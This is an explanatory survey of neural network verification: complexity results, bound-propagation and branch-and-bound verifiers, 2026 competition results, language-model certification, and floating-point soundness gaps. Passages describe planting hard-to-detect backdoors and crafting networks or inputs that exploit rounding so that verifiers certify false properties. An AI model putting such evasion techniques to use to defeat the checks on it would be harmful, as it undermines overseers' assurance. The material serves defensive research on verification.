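Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact way to turn any such formula into a ReLU network. Each variable gets one input, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the variable a, with input z, two ReLU units compute the literal "a" and two more compute "not a":

a: 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

not a: 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

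When z is 1, the first expression equals 1 and the second equals 0. When z is 0, it is the other way round.

For each clause, the next layer adds the three literals to get a sum s, and two units compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps s at 1. A clause therefore has the value 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 if none are. The output unit adds up the clause values, so for inputs of 0 and 1 the network's output is the number of clauses the assignment satisfies.

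In the example, the input (1, 0, 0) sets "a" to true and the other two variables to false. The first clause holds because "a" is true and the second because "b" is false, so the output is 2. The input (1, 1, 0) satisfies only the first clause, so the output is 1. If the allowed region is all inputs with values between 0 and 1, and the forbidden region is all outputs of at least 2, then the satisfying assignment (1, 0, 0) is an allowed input whose output is in the forbidden region.

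The network also accepts fractions, but they cannot bring the output to 2 unless the formula has a satisfying assignment. Wurm proves this by rounding every input above ½ up to 1 and every other input down to 0. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, each of its three literals was already exactly 0 before rounding, so the clause adds nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1, so the output never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. For example, (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) gives 0.6, while the rounded input (1, 1, 0) gives 1. For any formula, the output therefore reaches the total number of clauses only if a satisfying assignment exists.

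A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 4n + 2m + 1 units, and the translation takes time proportional to the formula's length. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 units, but its variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. A verifier that answered every such question in polynomial time could be used to solve 3SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

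Katz and colleagues used the same idea but tried to rule out fractions differently, by adding to each input a small group of units meant to detect any value not close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that these units accept every value between 0 and 1, and replaced them with units that work. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

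Verification is the reverse problem of determining whether *every* allowed input avoids the forbidden region. This problem is coNP-complete, so a "no" answer always has short evidence. When a verifier finds a violation, it can output the input that causes it, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network once on that input. A proof of safety may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and there is no known general way to shorten it.

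### Simpler networks and looser answers

Making a network narrow does not necessarily make it easy to verify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that reachability is still NP-complete when no layer has more than four units, provided the network can be as deep as necessary. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that restricting the width is not enough by itself. Networks with one unit per layer are easy to verify, and the case of two is open.

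Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Bournez and colleagues prove that, for networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, estimating the worst-case output is NP-hard for any guaranteed error below a quarter.

If a network uses a smooth function such as tanh instead of ReLU, the exact question involves exponentials. Bollig shows that deciding every property in a language covering several common smooth functions is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed about real arithmetic with exponentials, and nobody knows whether any algorithm solves that problem. This obstacle disappears if the verifier may ignore small margins, and Bournez and colleagues find that verification is then NP-complete again.

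Some properties more interesting than robustness are no harder to verify. Wurm proves that checking monotonicity, as in the braking-distance example, is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The same holds for a fairness property that requires the decision to stay the same when a protected attribute changes. An engineer can check these properties by translating them into a form that an existing verifier accepts.

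### Networks that run again and again

A controller repeatedly reads the state of the vehicle and acts on it. Bournez and colleagues study a simplified version of this loop, in which a network receives its own output as its next input. They prove that a network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer can, when run this way, simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

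The construction stores the tape in a single number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 0.484375 in decimal. A number that starts with the digit 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one that starts with 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets ReLU units, which can only compute continuous functions, distinguish them. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit brings the next symbol to the front. Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode a tape, so the network uses one of its four values as a flag that is set when the simulation reads an invalid digit and then stays set.

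The difficulty of verifying such a network depends on how many steps the property covers:

- If the input to the verifier spells out the time limit as one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose evidence may take exponential time to check. A limit of a million steps needs only 20 binary digits, so a short question can now refer to a very long run. For NEXP-complete problems, mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.
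- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network, however long it runs.

Proving that a controller does nothing dangerous in its first 20 steps is therefore very different from proving that it never does anything dangerous. Engineers can still prove the second property for a particular controller if they find an invariant, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. For example, if every state in a safe region leads back into that region after one step, a system that starts there can never leave, and checking one step is an ordinary reachability question. The theorem rules out a method that always finds such a proof or a violation. It also assumes numbers with unlimited precision, which no physical chip provides.

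### Backdoors and uncertain weights

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally until the input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels, and then gives the label the attacker chose. To find a backdoor, a verifier has to determine whether *there is* a patch such that *every* image carrying it gets that label, whereas a robustness check only has to determine whether every image in a given set keeps the same label.

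Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ when the pixels in the patch take values from a finite list. This class is one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, where each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most specialists doubt, no method can settle the question with a polynomial number of robustness checks. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels with 256 grey levels has about 10⁶⁰ versions for a scanner to search among.

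Many scanners search by letting pixel values vary continuously. Wurm gives a reason to distrust this. In the formula network, for example, an input of exactly ½ makes both "a" and "not a" equal to 0, although no assignment of true or false to "a" makes both false. Similarly, a continuous search can find a "trigger" that no patch of permitted pixel values could reproduce, and so raise a false alarm about a clean network.

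Weights can also be uncertain, even after training. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and analogue chips store every weight with a small error. A unit multiplies an incoming value u by a weight w. The product w·u is linear in the unknown u when w is a known constant, but if w may vary too, it is a product of two unknowns, and further layers multiply it by more. The verifier then has to handle polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

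Wurm shows that deciding whether any permitted combination of weights and inputs produces a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ includes every problem in NP and probably others. The result holds even for networks without ReLU units, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed, and even when each weight can vary only very slightly. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in the convolutional layers of most image networks. It is not known whether the problem is as hard when every weight appears only once.

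Many complete verifiers translate a network into linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables for the ReLU units. Wurm's result means engineers cannot expect to cover uncertain weights by adding them to this translation as variables. They need other methods, or they can use error-correcting codes to protect the memory that stores the weights.

### From "hard" to "unverifiable"

NP-completeness describes the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. It leaves open how many of the instances that arise in practice are easy, so these theorems do not prove that neural networks are unverifiable. The 1,201-unit network may be hard to verify because it encodes a hard logic puzzle, and engineers do not build pedestrian detectors that way.

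Katz and colleagues noted when they announced the result that programs that solve 3SAT often perform reasonably well despite the worst case. In their experiments, Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLU units, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. The difficulty depends mostly on how many units can switch between active and inactive inside the input region. If only k of them can, there are at most 2ᵏ linear cases, however large the rest of the network is. Most units may stay fixed within a small box around one photograph, but few would stay fixed across a region that contained every street scene, so the properties that are easiest to prove also tend to cover the fewest inputs.

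The worst-case objection also has limits. In some problems, a little random noise is enough to make the hard instances easy, which would explain why nobody meets them in practice. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this explanation mathematically by adding random noise to every weight and constant in a network. According to Wurm's summary, even then no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few researchers believe. This removes one reason for assuming that trained networks are easy to verify, but it does not show that they are hard, since a trained network is not a noisy copy of a logic puzzle. Bournez and colleagues likewise write that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

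People can also create hard instances on purpose. Wurm cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect. An engineer who trains a network in-house can reasonably hope it is not a worst case, but someone who downloads a network from a stranger has less reason to.

The theorems imply that no verifier for ReLU networks can be sound, complete and fast on every input unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that complete verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones use a faster approximation and are not guaranteed to give an answer. Engineers therefore have to plan for runs that time out or return "unknown", neither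 of which is evidence that the network is unsafe.

In theory, ordinary programs are harder to verify than machine-learning components. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a checker that could decide whether any given program prints "hello world" could also decide whether any program P ever stops. To find out, one would give it a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "hello world", which happens only if P stops. No such checker can exist, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

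Klein and colleagues verified seL4, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying all programs, but each team needed a proof about only one. Verifying a property of a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, which is easier than undecidable, so computational difficulty of this kind cannot make neural networks unverifiable either.

Complexity classes do not capture one remaining difference between verifying conventional software and verifying a trained network. seL4's developers knew why its code was supposed to work, so they could write invariants to guide the proof, and they could change code that was awkward to verify. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why a trained network's units, whether 1,201 or 100 million, produce the right answer. The verifier usually has to find the whole proof without that guidance, so worst-case complexity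 is harder to avoid than it is for a team of kernel developers.

These complexity results support the premise that proofs are hard to get, but not the "fundamental impossibility" that Serban and colleagues assert without argument. Given enough time, an algorithm can always determine whether a single pass through a ReLU network satisfies a written property. The strict impossibility results concern general methods for systems that run without a time limit, and they apply to conventional software too. Still, because proofs are hard to get, nobody should expect a verifier to be quick and conclusive on every network, and a designer cannot assume that a proof will arrive before the design has to be settled. Only measurements can show how large a network today's verifiers can handle.

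## What neural network verifiers prove in practice

The most successful verifiers carry bounds through the network layer by layer, which gives a range certain to contain every possible output. When that range is too wide to show whether the required property holds, they split the problem into cases and compute bounds for each one. Ladner and colleagues found that tools built this way did best in the 2026 verification competition, as they had the year before.

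### Carrying bounds through the layers

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. −x lies in the same range as x, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the property.

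The property still holds, because the network computes the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It allows both to be 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ lies between 0 and 1, so y has the same range. The two halves cover every allowed input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

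The error builds up in deeper networks because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes an experiment in which plain intervals replaced some of the tighter bounds inside digit-recognition networks. The final bounds hardly changed for a two-layer network, but they changed by about 4 to 6 for a four-layer network and by 750 or more for a six-layer network.

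The tighter bounds use straight lines instead of single numbers. If the input z to a ReLU unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit's output never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l) or falls below the line λz, for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. A method called CROWN does this for whole networks by working backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its lines until the bound is a single linear expression in the inputs.

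The slope of the lower line can be chosen freely, but a bad choice gives a looser bound. With slope 1 for h₁ and slope 0 for h₂, the example gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With equal slopes it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN improves an initial set of slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

### Splitting into cases

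Straight lines can be too loose as well. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network that shows this. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first unit is always active, because the sum is never negative, but the other can be active or inactive. Intervals give an upper bound of 3 on the output and straight lines give 2.5, while the true maximum is 2. To prove that the output never exceeds 2.2, a verifier therefore has to consider the undecided unit's two states separately. The output is 2x₁ if the unit is active and x₁ + x₂ if it is inactive, and neither can be more than 2.

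Verifiers automate this with a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient towards a violation. If the search succeeds, the property is false and the run ends.
2. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, the run ends.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit or an input range and split it in two.
4. Compute bounds for each case, drop the cases that are now proved, and keep splitting the others until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

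Each split can double the work, so 30 undecided units can mean more than a billion cases. This growth is the practical effect of the problem's NP-completeness. The verifier usually needs to check far fewer cases, because it can drop many early and because settling one unit often settles others. In the absolute-value network, fixing the sign of x settles both units.

Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, because its networks have only five inputs. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers mostly split on the network's units when the inputs are images.

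The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also reduces the computation needed for each case. It adds the condition that defines a case, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, instead of solving a separate linear program as older tools do. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of cases at once if they fit in its memory. In the experiments of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, dividing the weights between two processors left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. But once the verifier began splitting the problem into cases, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

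Other verifiers pass the network to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided unit has a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d and h ≤ z − l·(1 − d). Setting d to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver searches over the values of d. This search is faster when l and u are tight, so α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds before it passes smaller networks to such a solver.

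Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat each unit's state as a true-or-false statement and use a separate procedure to check whether a combination of states is possible. Reluplex was an early example for neural networks. NeuralSAT, a current tool, records impossible combinations so that it never tries them again. In the absolute-value network, it could record that the two units are never active together.

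### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits in 2026 included 20 seconds for classifying a sentence, 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu property and eight minutes for a traffic sign. Teams chose among three equally priced types of Amazon cloud machine, and most chose one that had a mid-range graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

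A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, meaning each set of related tasks, scored 100. Speed earned nothing extra. Thirteen tools competed in the main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks:

| Place | Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
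|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It combines published techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. The same group's older tool, nnenum, won the first competition in 2020 and came eleventh this time, though it ran without a graphics processor. Building a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years of specialist programming. Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes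 with no evidence that others can inspect, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

Verifiers have improved greatly since Katz and colleagues first checked the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, when some queries took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries within the time limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The competition applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out, and some of the counterexamples come from those networks.

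α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main-track tasks, but this does not mean that it could answer 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. Researchers proposed the benchmarks, often with current tools in mind, and the participants voted on which ones to include in the main track. Nearly a third of the tasks, 1,080 of them, come from one benchmark with tiny sentence classifiers. On the other hand, the designers of several image benchmarks removed the tasks that a simple bound method could already prove, which lowers the success rate. On one collection of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of what remained. On another set, which its designer chose partly because the same tool had timed out on many of the tasks, it settled 63%.

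SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes straight-line bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap comes from the filtering and from SuperSimple's slower hardware, but the pattern makes sense because finding one bad input is usually much easier than ruling out every bad input.

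### Network size and the size of the question

The benchmarks range from networks with about a hundred weights to one with 138 million. What a proof would establish varies just as much, and it does not grow with the network:

| Benchmark | Weights and constants | Inputs that one query covers | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of a simple controlled system within fixed limits | The safety certificate is valid |
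| safeNLP | 4,000 | A box around the numerical encodings of a sentence's paraphrases | Same class throughout |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges for five flight measurements | Limits on the advice given |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small image, each colour value changed by up to 1/255 | Same class throughout |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | One indoor view, with tiny movements of the camera | Same class throughout |
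| VGG-16 | 138 million | One photograph, with anything from one pixel to all of them changed | Same class throughout |

Some of the 18 verification queries for VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million weights, let only a few pixels change. A single pixel can affect at most 576 of the roughly 3.2 million units in the first layer, because each unit takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The verifier can compute the rest of that layer exactly, as in an ordinary run of the network. The change reaches more units in later layers, but most of the network's size adds little to the difficulty of such a query.

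The two vision transformers are much smaller, and harder to verify for their size. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences each other part. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities together, and straight lines approximate the products poorly. To make verification feasible, the designers used only two and three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of test images correctly, on a collection of ten classes where ordinary image networks score well above 90%. A proof about one of them shows that verifiers can handle attention, but the classifier is too inaccurate to use in a car.

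MetaRoom comes from indoor robotics and covers camera movement, which does happen in practice. Its queries allow shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of about 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h travels the length of that shift in less than a microsecond.

Cersyve has some of the smallest networks in the competition, but its proofs establish the most about the systems they concern. Each network includes a simple model of a system, its controller and a learned safety certificate, which marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must show, for every state within the limits, that the marked states respect the safety constraints and that the system never leaves them once inside. Such an invariant can establish safety over an unlimited run. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, proving six certificates valid and finding violations in the other six. They could do so because a few numbers,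 such as positions and speeds, describe the whole system, and "unsafe" is defined by those numbers.

Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, shows that industry can use properties other than robustness. Its networks estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft part. Some queries check that the estimate moves in the right direction when sensor readings shift, and others check that it stays in an expected range when the readings stay in theirs. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks.

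The closest thing to a pedestrian detector is a version of YOLO, a popular object detector, that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. The property to be proved is that, under every small change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this and still miss a second person in the same image, or report people who are not there.

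### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of length 20, too many to check one by one. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can query the model but not inspect its internals may have to try every sequence in the worst case. Researchers therefore have to find structure that lets them check many sequences at once.

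One approach uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. A box or other simple shape around these lists contains infinitely many points, and a verifier can carry it through the layers as it would a box of images. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the smallest version (124 million weights) of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It takes a small box around the embeddings of one prompt and checks whether, for every point in the box, a given part of the attention mechanism focuses on the same token and whether the model predicts the same next token.

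For boxes of radius 0.001, the verifier certified that the focus stays the same in 70.2% of cases in the first layer. Attacks had already broken 27.3% of the cases, so at most 72.7% could have been certified. In the second layer it certified 47.9%, although up to 78.1% might have been stable. With a radius of 0.002, it certified the next token for 45 of 50 prompts when it compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when it considered the whole vocabulary.

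These results are impressive for a complete language model, but they have two serious limits. First, the results beyond the first layer rely on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues obtained by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 attempts to break their certificates, which is good evidence but not proof, because sampling can miss the worst case. Second, the boxes are very small. By their calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token replacement. The original prompt is therefore the only actual text in the box, and the certificate does not cover changing even one word.

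*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) checks how well simpler networks match the parts of GPT-2's layers they stand in for. Researchers trying to understand a language model often train such stand-ins because people can attach readable labels to their units. For each layer, the input set encloses the internal values that paraphrases of a sentence produce there. The property to verify is that, for every point in the set, the stand-in's output differs from the true value by at most δ in every coordinate.

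For one type of stand-in, the gap at layer 1 could typically be proven to be below 1, which is about as much as the model's own internal values change when someone rewords the sentence. The gap grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that the mismatch was real and not just the result of loose bounds. Retraining the stand-in at layer 6 cut the provable gap by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 strongest features people would read off for a sentence, only two or three could be proven to remain among the strongest after rewording.

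These results do not show that GPT-2 behaves well. The model changed its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word. Ladner and Althoff also verified each layer separately. To prove something about the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the input set they assumed for the next. At layer 6, the sets they could handle were about five times too small for this.

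Agarwal and colleagues instead replace the model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time and scores it by multiplying numbers attached to its transitions. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for checking such machines. They propose rewriting a transformer with one attention layer as a network that reads its input step by step, then approximating that network with an automaton. The inputs are all strings up to a chosen length. The property is that the model and the automaton produce nearly the same distribution of texts, and it is tested statistically, with a stated confidence, using samples of the model's output.

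The approximation needs a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two-token beginnings alone would need 2.5 billion rows. The method may suit small vocabularies and help researchers understand what attention can compute, but it is far from practical for a working language model.

Bounds for attention are improving. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier linear bounds into tighter ones and proves robustness in many cases where existing methods fail. For large models, some researchers seek a statistical guarantee instead. *CluCERT* (2025) uses randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a text. It shows, with high confidence but not certainty, that the predicted label stays the same when words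 are swapped for synonyms. It needs no access to the weights, so it can work on commercial models whose weights are private.

### Chosen inputs and operating conditions

Most of the image queries, and the next-token results for GPT-2, concern local robustness around one chosen input. The number of inputs such a proof covers can be misleading. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image may go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of the image, all of which look the same to a person. A photograph of the same scene taken a second later is not among them, because most of its colour values will differ by more than one step. Proofs around 10,000 test photographs would therefore leave out nearly everything a car's camera will ever record.

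Athavale and colleagues try to remove the dependence on chosen inputs by verifying global robustness, which compares every pair of nearby inputs in the input space. Requiring every such pair to get the same class would force the network to give the same answer everywhere, so they require it only when the network is highly confident about both inputs. The class can then change across a zone of low confidence, where a system might ask a person to decide.

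This guarantee is much stronger, but proving it takes more computation because the verifier has to analyse two runs of the network at once. Earlier tools could handle networks with about 15 ReLU units. The new method handles networks with up to 500, or with six layers of 50, including one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Networks of these sizes are useful on small devices, but a modern image network has millions of units.

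Another way to cover more than one photograph is to generate the images with a second network. One competition benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. The inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so a small range of these five numbers can describe realistic changes to a scene. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the intended one. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 tasks and found violations in 12. Unlike robustness, this property compares the output with the correct answer, but only for scenes the generator can produce, and the proof assumes that the generator draws the vehicle at the intended distance.

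Even a globally robust network can give wrong answers. If a detector labels a person in a wheelchair as a bicycle, a proof of robustness around that image guarantees only that the detector will make the same mistake on every image the proof covers. Researchers exclude such cases by reporting certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the network is proved robust around it and classifies it correctly. They can do this for test images, which people have already labelled, but not for the unlabelled images that a car receives on the road.

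## The gap between the proved model and the running system

Suppose a verifier has proved that a pedestrian detector gives the same answer under every small change to one image. The proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. The detector in the car computes with limited precision, and the order of its operations can depend on the hardware. It is therefore a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

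### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The usual format, single precision, takes up 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can store only even numbers, so a computer has to round 2²⁴ + 1, and by default it rounds down to 2²⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the effect with a short sum:

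2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact answer is 1. A computer working from left to right in single precision gets 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first step. It would get 1 if it subtracted before adding the 1, or if it used 64-bit double precision.

Every unit in a network adds up a list of products, and engineers rarely control the order of addition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, does not record this order. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and compute the parts in parallel. The software that runs the network may also choose among several algorithms for the same layer, or merge two layers to save time. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same image.

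Input scaling, like arithmetic, can make the running system differ from the proved model. Alberti and colleagues note that systems often rescale a network's inputs in separate code that the verifier does not check. Suppose an engineer wants a proof to cover a change of one brightness step in a pixel, which is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system divides every pixel by 0.25 before the network receives it, that step becomes 4/255 at the network's input, so a proof for changes of up to 1/255 there covers only a quarter of a step.

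### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network computed exactly. They call it practically sound if everything it proves is true of the deployed network, whichever of its possible outputs the environment produces.

A verifier that uses floating-point numbers can still be theoretically sound if it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues proved that this does not make it practically sound, even for adding known numbers. If the verifier adds them in the same order as the deployed system, with the same precision and rounding, its bounds contain the deployed result. But if the system may use any order, some inputs and some order will always give a result outside the verifier's bounds. For example, a verifier that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right in 32-bit floating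 point never has to round, so its bounds contain only 1. A system that adds 2²⁴ and 1 first rounds the sum to 2²⁴, then subtracts 2²⁴ and outputs 0.

A verifier also cannot solve this by always adding the largest numbers first, because another order may give a lower result. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. Methods based on straight-line bounds, such as CROWN, have the same weakness because they reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum.

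To test real tools, the team altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on where it ran. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, went from 0.11% to 98.11% when it received ten images at a time instead of one. A practically sound verifier should refuse to certify any image for such networks. The team tried eight verifiers on five altered networks:

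| What the hidden behaviour depends on | Verifiers that always detected it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | None |
| Order of operations, easiest case | All eight |
| Order of operations, harder case | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
| Order of operations, hardest case | None |

The other four were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The last two supply techniques used in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. The failures on precision are more troubling, since both formats are in common use. In the hardest case, the hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the team tried. Missing it counts as a failure only if a verifier must allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues argue that it must, because few engineers can list the orders their system might use.

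Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit rounding errors without altering the network. They used networks they had trained to resist small image changes. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the certified region for an image that the real software classified differently. They found such images for several of the methods that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, uses to compute the same layer.

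### How much rounding matters for an ordinary network

These examples show that false proofs exist, but not that an engineer is likely to meet one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the best evidence on this. The work concerns a simple kind of certifier, which compares the score of the winning class with each of the others. It certifies an image if the winner's lead m satisfies

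m > L·ε,

where ε is the largest allowed change to the image and L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. Murray started with a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had formally verified in earlier work and that computes with exact fractions. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding in the network.

Murray found false certificates for all three normally trained image classifiers tested, but only for image changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray found none at the sizes researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. When Murray deliberately altered the networks to amplify rounding errors, false certificates appeared at those sizes for 24 of 9,549 certified digit images and 370 (7.9%) of the certified colour photographs. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, down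 from 98.40%, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the change.

Rounding gives engineers little reason to distrust a proof about a network they trained in-house, but much more reason if the weights came from an unknown source.

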